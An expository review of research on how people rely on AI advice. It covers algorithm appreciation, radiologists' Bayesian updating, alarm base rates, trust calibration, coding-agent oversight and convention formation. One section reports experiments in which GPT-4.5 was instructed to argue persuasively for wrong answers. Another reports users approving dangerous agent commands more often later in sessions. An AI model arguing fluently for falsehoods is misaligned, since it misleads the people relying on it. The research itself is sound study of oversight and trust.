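In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight if they believed an algorithm had produced it than if they believed other people had. Many researchers had taken the results above to mean that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label, so any difference in reliance had to come from what people assumed about the source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the estimate if it supposedly came from an algorithm and 30% if it supposedly came from other people. The gap was similar for predictions of where songs would place in the charts (37% and 21%) and of how attractive one stranger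 would find another (38% and 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attractiveness result, the researchers on average expected people to rely more on the human advice.

The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is that Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. The two papers agree about people who haven't seen one. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who hadn't seen a mistake either, preferred the model or were indifferent.

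Another difference is that Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with another advisor, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants compared it with themselves. To measure how much this matters, Logg and colleagues used Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task but left out the stage in which people see results. They found that 88% of people chose the model over another participant's forecast, but only 66% chose it over their own. Egocentric discounting therefore accounts for part of what looks like aversion to algorithms, but not all of it, because seeing the model err put people off even when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

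The measures also differ. A person who gives an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45 still relies slightly more on their own. Logg and colleagues count this as appreciation because human advice received less weight. If the same person had to choose one forecaster, as Dietvorst and colleagues required, they might well choose themselves and appear averse to the algorithm.

People can prefer algorithms to human advisors and still accept too little correction from them. In an experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one random person's guess and the algorithm's advice as based on the guesses of 314 people. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the single guess and close to 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the single guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but underweighted it by more.

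### Radiologists and Bayesian updating

These were students and online workers guessing about unfamiliar things. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; results first circulated in 2023) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, so the experiment is now more useful for understanding how experts combine evidence than for judging what current software can do.

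For each X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability of several conditions and recommended whether to follow up. They always saw the image, and sometimes also the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Agarwal and colleagues judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

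By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Showing them the patient's clinical history did, reducing their average distance from the standard by 4%. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, moving their own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. In a survey at the end, only 16% called the AI inaccurate.

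Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this behaviour with Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It is easiest to state in odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Their model of a radiologist is:

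log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. For a perfect Bayesian, b and d both equal 1, and the strength takes into account what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b being smaller than d, which means the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own.

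Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI makes a prediction that is four times as likely with the condition as without it. If this were entirely new evidence, the odds should rise to 4 to 4, or 50%. A radiologist with b = 0.5 treats the prediction as only twice as likely (the square root of four) and ends up at 2 to 4, or 33%. That is too low, but closer to the right answer than 20% was. Agarwal and colleagues show that AI predictions would always help radiologists if this were their only error.

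But the AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray, and the radiologist may already have taken into account the shadow that led to it. If, given what the radiologist has seen, the prediction is only 1.5 times as likely with the condition as without it, the correct probability is 27%, and the radiologist who went to 33% has moved too far. The model that best fits the data combines automation neglect with this failure to allow for shared evidence.

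This complicates the claim that experts are too stubborn. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, but urging them to give it more would make their assessments worse where its prediction repeated what they had already noticed. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount valid findings.

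### Physicians with a chatbot

A trial with GPT-4 in late 2023 seemed to offer simpler evidence for this view. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use conventional references, and half could also use ChatGPT. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

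Physicians' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The chatbot alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. It seems the physicians would have done much better if they had copied its answers.

However, the researchers had refined the prompt that produced those answers, whereas the physicians wrote their own. Some physicians may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the result and that training in it could help. The physicians also didn't record a diagnosis before consulting the chatbot, so we can't tell from the scores how often they rejected a correct suggestion. The chatbot's score comes from three attempts at six cases. It scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, but the confidence interval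 ran from 2 to 30.

The trial shows that physicians given access to a capable system don't necessarily perform as well as it does. It doesn't show whether they asked the system the wrong questions or dismissed its answers. Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial in Pakistan doesn't settle this question, because it had no unaided group.

### What rejected advice does to confidence

If an experiment records only people's answers, anyone who rejects advice appears unaffected by it. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld tested whether such people really are unaffected in a study of 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. According to *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026), each participant had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much the other player had given in return.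 Participants then rated their confidence, saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, and made a final prediction. The researchers always set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction.

Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected the advice and kept their answer. This could be sensible, since disagreement from a competent source is a reason for doubt even when it isn't reason enough to switch. But Salvador notes that there was no group without advice, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

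The experiment also separated people whose confidence matched their accuracy from those whose confidence didn't. In the first group, 48% of people with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. In the second group, confidence made less difference. The advice was scripted, so the results help show when people take advice, but they don't show that anyone missed a useful correction.

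### Why ignoring alarms can be reasonable

Some apparent stubbornness is a response to arithmetic. Suppose that 2% of patients have a serious condition. A warning system detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 18 | 2 | 20 |
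| Doesn't have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms (15.5%) are true. The system is good by most standards, but healthy patients are so numerous that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. Someone who ignored every alarm and assumed that all patients were healthy would be right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who always accepted the system's result. By Schemmer and colleagues' measure, the first person's under-reliance would be 100%.

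Someone who ignored every alert would be right about most of them but would miss every patient who needed treatment, so accuracy is the wrong test here. There are about 5.4 false alarms for each true one, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if catching one true case matters more than avoiding 5.4 wasted responses. It surely does for sepsis, at least when the response is a closer look and not a risky treatment. It may not for a minor drug interaction. Clinicians' low adherence to alerts from a decision support system such as AI Consult therefore doesn't prove that they are biased against it.

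The right response to the same alarm can also differ between patients. In this example, an alarm multiplies the odds of illness by nine. That raises the probability of illness from 2% to 15.5% for an average patient, but from 10% to 50% for a patient whom the nurse already considers 10% likely to be ill. A nurse who acts on the alarm for the second patient but not for the first is using the system well.

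Experience can make this harder to see. If alarms are independent, nearly one user in five will see only false alarms in their first ten, and if reputations are easier to lose than to gain, some of those users will stop checking the alarms. Reducing false alarms would help them more than advice about trust. Raising the specificity to 99% would make about 65% of alarms true, whereas raising the sensitivity to 99% would make only about 17% true.

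### What makes people rely too much or too little

People's confidence in their own answers is one of the clearest predictors of whether they will reject a machine's advice. In their second experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues made the task feel easier for some people by paying them for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. These people became more confident in themselves but not significantly more so in the model, and they chose the model less often. Self-confidence is a good guide to whether to use a model only for people who tend to be more confident when they are more accurate.

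Expertise also makes people less receptive to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 professionals in US national security on four questions, including whether Britain would trigger its exit from the European Union by July 2017. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, whether from people or an algorithm. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. But the accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened.

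By contrast, experience helped in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where the very experienced radiologists resisted far more of the wrong suggestions than the beginners did. The independence that protects experts from bad advice can also lead them to reject good advice, and which effect is larger depends on how often the system is right. Under-reliance isn't confined to experts and has also appeared among players in trivia tournaments.

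People also seem to accept less correction when they answer first, because they then have a position to defend. In most of the experiments that found heavy deference, people saw the advice with the question or could get it before they answered. In Logg and colleagues' estimation tasks, participants had already answered, and they moved less than halfway towards nearly perfect advice. These experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

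In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people relied less on a system after seeing it fail, while research on complacency suggests that a long run without visible errors makes people rely on a system more. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still favoured a computer's advice on logic problems after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also saw only 10 or 15 forecasts before making their choice, enough to discover that a model is imperfect but hardly enough to learn which of its answers to trust.

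## The view that experience together calibrates trust

New users of an AI system have little evidence of how good it is, so they judge it by its reputation or manner. On this view, that is why some defer too much and others too little. After months of working with the system, they have seen it succeed and fail, so their trust should have moved closer to its actual reliability. Researchers call the match between trust and reliability "trust calibration". The view concerns what people learn from a system's track record, though long acquaintance may also let partners develop shared conventions.

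### How trust follows performance

The idea is older than chatbots. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose pumps they could control by hand or leave on automatic. When a pump began to malfunction, trust in the automation fell. It then recovered gradually, and only in part, while the fault continued. A simplified form of their model is:

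trust now = a × trust before + b × current performance − c × current fault

The full model also includes the previous run's performance and faults. Because trust depends partly on earlier trust, a single failure has a lasting effect. Suppose that a is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 20 points. After one trouble-free run, trust is still 12 points lower than it would have been, and after two it is about 7 points lower.

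In their 2004 review, Lee and See describe a loop in which trust affects whether people rely on a system, relying on it lets them see how it performs, and what they see changes their trust. Failures usually affect trust more than successes do, as Yaniv and Kleinberger found with human advisors. A person who stops using a system after an early failure won't see it improve, so their trust may not recover.

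Lee and See add that trust can be right on average but too coarse. If a system is right 90% of the time but makes all its mistakes on one kind of case, a user who expects 90% accuracy everywhere is well calibrated overall but will still accept every mistake.

### Repairing trust after a failure

Designers can try to restore trust by having a system apologise or explain itself. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, people distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

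The timing of a repair attempt also matters. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner simulated an office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises restored trust if the robot made them when it next asked people to follow it, but not if it made them straight after the mistake. Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had a robot co-worker fail three times. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst, but none of them fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

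An apology can restore users' trust in a system without making its next answer more likely to be right. If the fault remains, their trust is then worse calibrated than before. An explanation can help calibrate trust if people learn from it which cases to watch for.

### Five conversations with a chatbot

Unlike a pump or a warning light, a chatbot can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether five short conversations teach people how far to trust a chatbot.

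In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor was always right, a "mixed" one was right twice and an "unhelpful" one was always wrong. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

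In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the advisor always disagreed with the student's first answer and was right about half the time, whatever its record. Advisors with a helpful record persuaded 95% of students, those with a mixed record 80%, and those with an unhelpful record 61%. Students had learned something from the record, although only the gap between the helpful and unhelpful advisors was clearly significant on this measure.

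The students hadn't learned as much as they could have. When a question has two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the other answer must be correct. Students who relied on the unhelpful advisor's record would have rejected its answer every time, yet most accepted it. They may have felt they had little to lose, since the researchers had picked the question each student was least sure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

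In the second experiment, 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never learned the correct answers. The differences in the advisors' persuasion rates disappeared, with rates of 90%, 88% and 89%. In a survey afterwards, students rated the helpful advisor as wrong less often than the other two, but noticing this difference hadn't affected whom they followed.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some students had conversations with the advisor, while others saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. This time, each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Everyone it persuaded therefore gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. A fourth experiment compared an LLM with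 human advisors. The table shows the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer in the final trial of each experiment.

| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | LLM, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | LLM, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | LLM, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
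| 3 | LLM, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | LLM, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | LLM, conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human, conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The figures in the paper's abstract, 67% versus 21% with feedback and 38% versus 48% without it, come from the conversations in the third experiment. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that people without feedback prefer bad advisors.

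Feedback made people less likely to follow the unhelpful advisor (21% instead of 48%) but more likely to follow the helpful one (67% instead of 38%), even though both were wrong in the final trial. Averaged over the two advisors, about as many people gave up a right answer with feedback (44%) as without it (43%). People learned which advisor to trust but not how to judge its individual claims, and a good record made a false claim more convincing. People who use an AI system that is usually right are in much the same position.

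Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and people lose it rather than gain it. That fits the early conversations, in which people already followed the advisor most of the time. It fits the third experiment less well, because a good record with feedback seems to have greatly increased persuasion. In an exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment, persuasion by the LLM also rose, from 74% in the first trial to 90% after a helpful record. Trust has little room to grow when people start by accepting four answers in five.

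### What people learned about the advisor

With feedback, people followed helpful one-line hints more than unhelpful ones, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between hints and conversations in how much the source's record mattered. On a secondary measure, change in confidence, the record mattered more in conversations, but the difference was only just significant. So people may simply have learned how often the source was right, as they would with a thermometer. Conversation made the LLM more persuasive, but there's little sign that it built a special kind of trust.

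Human advisors gained much less from a good record. In the fourth experiment, 263 adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, always with feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%, including cases where the advisor had agreed with them from the start. The researchers suggest that human advisors undermined their own good records by explaining right answers badly. When arguing for a correct answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, including one claim that Mount Everest isn't a mile high, while the LLM did so in about 5%.

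Students could tell that an advisor was unreliable but not why. After the first experiment, they rated on seven-point scales how likely the advisor was to have made honest errors and how likely it was to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers. The unhelpful advisor scored 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction, and the mixed one scored 4.9 for both. In fact, the model argued for wrong answers because it was instructed to, and it could answer the questions correctly when asked to.

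Students probably could not have told an honest mistake from a deliberate one, because both would have looked like a fluent argument followed by a notice that the answer was wrong. They heard the advisor argue only one side of each question and never saw what it would have answered without instructions. The distinction matters because a user can still ask a chatbot about history if it is only weak at probability, but if someone has set it up to mislead, its history answers are suspect too, and a long run of accurate answers is less reassuring.

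The experiments without feedback were a particularly hard test. People outside the laboratory can check advice against their own knowledge, and someone who sees a chatbot get their own field wrong may distrust it elsewhere. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people judged the quality of human advisors without learning the answers. In their own experiments, they largely prevented students from using their knowledge as a check by choosing questions so that, in the first four conversations, students were confidently wrong as often as they were confidently right. Even across all the questions, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so their confidence was a much poorer guide than that of a programmer whose firm opinions are usually correct.

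Still, students who received no feedback in the third experiment resisted many false claims. In the first four conversations, the advisor persuaded them of 81% of the true answers it argued for and 48% of the false ones. In the fifth, they followed the unhelpful advisor at least as readily as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough of their answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Nobody was paid for accuracy, and five conversations in one sitting may not show well what people learn over a year.

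### Inertia and learning

People who do receive feedback may not revise their opinion each time. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks with an AI system: ten in grammar, ten in travel planning and ten that involved questions about images. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated its future accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian benchmark:

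expected accuracy = (S × prior + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

The prior is the person's starting estimate, and S is the number of observed cases it counts as. If someone starts at 90% and S is 10, one success should raise the estimate to 10/11, or 90.9%, and one failure should lower it to 9/11, or 81.8%. The failure changes the estimate about nine times as much as the success does. People who expect a system to succeed should therefore react more strongly to its failures, and the extra weight they give to failures isn't necessarily a bias.

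On average, ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.49). This average combines two different patterns and doesn't show that people generally learn slowly. In 67.3% of cases the rating didn't move, while among the ratings that did move, the slope was 0.95, almost the full amount. Biswas and colleagues call the step between feedback and any visible change the belief update gate. They offer the higher slope only as a description, because it leaves out the cases in which people responded least.

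A person may learn from an experience without changing their rating. In the example above, a success should raise the estimate by less than one point, so someone who rates in multiples of ten could update correctly without moving the slider. Biswas and colleagues also mention fatigue and a lack of incentive to report small changes as possible reasons.

Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the people whose ratings never moved in 30 tasks, because small changes should add up. Their ratings stayed about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. People who changed their rating at least once started just as far off but were 21 points off by the end of a task. That improvement supports the view that experience calibrates trust, but it required prompt feedback on every case, and 21 points is still a large error.

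Larger surprises were more likely to change a rating. For surprises of the same size, ratings changed slightly less often when the AI had been right. This could mean that failures get more attention, or simply that a high rating has little room to rise.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

Records from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, cover much longer use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's own agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

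Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

That would be a sensible way to calibrate oversight, but both numbers might rise for other reasons. Anthropic points out that some people may just be changing a default that never suited them. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before their 750th session, leaving the satisfied ones in the figures. And a user who no longer approves each action has to interrupt to stop one, so interruptions could rise without any improvement in judgment.

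People also interrupt for different reasons. By Anthropic's count, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had what they needed. To show that trust is calibrated, researchers would have to compare the interruptions with the agent's mistakes.

Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct these agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of logs from real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted at a stable rate of between 3.5% and 5.2%. They pushed back far more often once the agent had finished, after roughly 46% of prompts. A steady overall rate is compatible with Anthropic's figures if new users keep arriving, but it does not independently support the idea that people interrupt more as they gain experience.

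Permission prompts are a less encouraging example of learning from experience. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

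Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Still, the decline matches the learned carelessness that Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

Programmers also get better feedback on an agent's code than on its actions. Faulty code often fails to run, while a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished program. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used agents for a median of 12 months. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance.

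Developers who knew about other people's accidents with agents weren't more cautious either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. These are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show how anyone's habits changed, and people who take more risks with agents may also read more about them.

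### Where work supplies feedback

People can learn from a system's track record only if they find out whether it was right soon enough to connect the outcome with what the system said. This is easy for trivia players, who hear the answer at once, and for programmers, who can run a test within seconds. In the sepsis case at UC Davis, Beebe doubted the alert, and the negative blood test gave her some evidence about whether it was right.

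The feedback is often one-sided. A biopsy can soon expose a false alarm on a mammogram, but a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed may not be found for years. An employer who follows an AI system's advice to reject an applicant never sees how that applicant would have done. If a patient recovers after a doctor treats them in response to an alert, the recovery doesn't show whether the alert was correct.

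Jones and colleagues note that advice about careers or diet may take a long time to prove right or wrong, and that many other things affect the result. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors harder for them to notice.

When errors are rare, users learn slowly even from prompt and complete feedback. A system that errs 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of getting 50 answers in a row right, and one that errs three times as often still has about a 22% chance. A user would need to see about 300 correct answers without a single error to rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 1%. If the user is concerned about one kind of case that makes up a twentieth of the work, seeing 300 examples of it would take about 6,000 cases. No nurse will remember that many sepsis alerts, but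 a hospital could record which ones were right and tell its staff.

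## How partners develop shared conventions

Colleagues who work together for years learn how often each is right, and they also develop shorthand and routines, such as a nickname for a difficult machine or an understanding about who checks the figures. Many of these are conventions, which are ways of coordinating that partners have settled on through use, although other ways would have worked as well. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of driving on the right. If all drivers do it, they can avoid collisions without knowing where anyone else is going, but driving on the left would work too. Partners develop many of their conventions by correcting each other, and they need fewer corrections once a convention is in place.

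### From descriptions to names

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, recorded pairs of students developing shared conventions in about 25 minutes. The students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, described the figures in a set order so that the other, the matcher, could arrange her cards the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the cards in a new order each time. Psychologists call this kind of task a reference game.

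Suppose one figure looks vaguely like a wading bird. In the first round the director might say, "It's sort of a bird on one leg, with a square sticking out behind." Two of the matcher's cards fit that, so she asks whether the beak points left. "No, right," he says, "and the leg's really thin." In the second round he describes "the bird with the thin leg, facing right", and she replies, "Oh, the heron." After that he just says "the heron". He learned from her question which details she needed, and he could be sure she understood the name because she had supplied it.

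Directors in the experiment's eight pairs used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of times they spoke per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of figures in the first round but only 3% in the last. The pairs had an error rate of only 2%.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that a description is a proposal, which the matcher can accept, question or replace. The pair move on only when both believe the matcher has understood. Afterwards the director can reuse the description she accepted and leave out the details that led up to it.

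If directors were instead giving just enough information to single out each figure, their descriptions should have become shorter towards the end of every round, when fewer cards remained. In the first round, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each successive card, but in the sixth they shrank by only 0.4. Directors had less to cut by then, but the fall was also smaller in proportion (roughly 43% from the first card to the last, compared with 76% in the first round, if the decline was steady). By the sixth round, the pairs seem to have been using agreed names that depended little on which other cards were left.

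Speakers need responses from their listeners to develop these names, not just practice at describing shapes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back. The names also differ from pair to pair. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, cite a large study in which meanings settled within each pair but diverged between pairs. Another pair might call the heron "the broken umbrella", and anyone who joined them would have to learn that name.

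### Agents that train with copies of themselves

Software agents can develop conventions without a human partner. In self-play, an agent plays a game many times with a copy of itself and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. This works well for chess because all optimal strategies in a two-player contest are interchangeable against an optimal opponent, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains. But in a cooperative game, two equally good strategies can fail completely when each partner uses a different one.

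Hu and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settled on one of the nine and scored a perfect 1.0 with their training partners. Agents from separate training runs failed to coordinate when paired, because nothing distinguishes the nine levers from one another. Two strangers who each settle on one of the nine at random have a one-in-nine chance of matching, for an average of 0.11 points.

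As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose other-play, which shuffles the interchangeable levers during training, so that lever 3 for one copy of the agent may be lever 7 for the other. An agent that always picks lever 3 then matches its partner a ninth of the time. The lever worth 0.9 has no equivalent, so shuffling doesn't affect it, and two copies that both pick it score 0.9 every time. Agents trained this way scored a tenth below the maximum but coordinated with partners they hadn't trained with. However, those partners had also trained by other-play, and a person might choose differently, for example by pulling the lever on the left.

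*ConventionPlay* defines two agents' compatibility by the score they get together. Two agents that each score 1.0 with their own copies may score 1.0 together, which means their conventions are compatible, or 0, which means they aren't. A developer who tests an agent only with its copy can't tell whether its conventions will be compatible with any other partner's.

Players who meet repeatedly can use their history to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game with identical levers in which each player sees a different numbering that stays the same from round to round. The players can't rely on both choosing "number 1" to match, but once they happen to pick the same lever, they can both stay with it. With ten levers and random choices, the first match takes ten rounds on average. It takes an average of 5.5 rounds if one player stays with one lever while the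 other tries each in turn, though they would still have to coordinate on who does which.

### Cooking with a stranger

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. They can't stand in the same place, so they need some understanding of who fetches what and which way to walk round the counter.

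Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but when paired with a computer model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The same pattern held with real people, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues explain that an agent that assumes its partner is optimal, or similar to itself, can settle on routines that people neither understand nor fit into. For instance, it might wait at a counter for an onion that its copy would always have passed.

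Part of the advantage in simulation came from training for the same partner used in the test. In a further experiment, taking the human into account helped a planning algorithm only when it had an exact model of the human it was playing with. Nobody has an exact model of a real person, so it makes sense that the advantage shrank with real people. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains to agents adapting to how the human played.

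Developers can also train an agent with partners that follow many different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played a cooking game with four agents. In one kitchen, only the agent trained this way beat the average score of people paired with an expert human, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.045). Fewer than half of the 5,000 game situations this agent encountered with people clearly matched a particular convention, so some of its advantage may have come from coping with unfamiliar situations rather than recognising what its partner was doing.

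Training an agent with varied partners doesn't help much if they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows an agent playing with someone who preferred to make tomato soup. The agent ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which produced mixed soups that nobody had ordered. It had trained with partners that followed different conventions but all aimed for the best score, while this person had a different goal.

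### Task rules and partner conventions

Shih and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, propose that an agent should learn the rules of a task separately from the conventions of a partner. In their example, someone who plays basketball with a new friend already knows the game and only has to learn how the friend likes to play. Two old friends who try a new sport must learn its rules but can still draw on what they know about each other. They therefore give the agent one component for the task, which it can reuse with a new partner, and another for the partner, which it can reuse on a new task.

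The distinction affects what an AI system ought to learn from a correction. If a programmer tells a coding assistant to put tests in a separate folder, that is one person's or team's preference, and the assistant shouldn't impose it on everyone. If the programmer points out that a function divides by zero, that is an error for any user. A system that can't tell these corrections apart may mistake a preference for a general rule, or treat a bug as a matter of preference.

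It is sometimes hard to tell whether a correction reflects a partner's preference or a requirement of the task. A manager who asks for short reports, for example, may prefer them or may have to meet a regulator's page limit. One correction usually isn't enough to tell, but the same correction from several unrelated partners suggests that it concerns the task.

### Whether language models develop shorthand

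*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested whether LLMs form conventions on their own, since they learn from text in which people often shorten references and usually have the conversation history available. Five models that could read images described four pictures over six rounds, with GPT-4 as the listener. Under basic instructions, the three strongest models wrote longer descriptions over the rounds and kept introducing new words. The other two mostly repeated themselves.

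When told to write less, the strongest models were briefer but still changed their wording, so the listener had to interpret a new label each time. They behaved much like people only when also told to reuse earlier words. GPT-4 did better as a listener, becoming more accurate over the rounds at close to the human rate.

Researchers have since trained models to do this without being told. For *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for passages where a character mentions something again in fewer words. They trained two small models to prefer these shorter phrases for later mentions but keep the full description for the first. In a game about everyday objects, one model's messages shrank by 26% over six rounds and the other's by 14%. The better model ended at 31 characters per message, compared with 17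 for people. The human figure is a demanding benchmark because the researchers excluded the 35.5% of participants whose wording kept changing, some of whom had apparently thought they were supposed to vary it.

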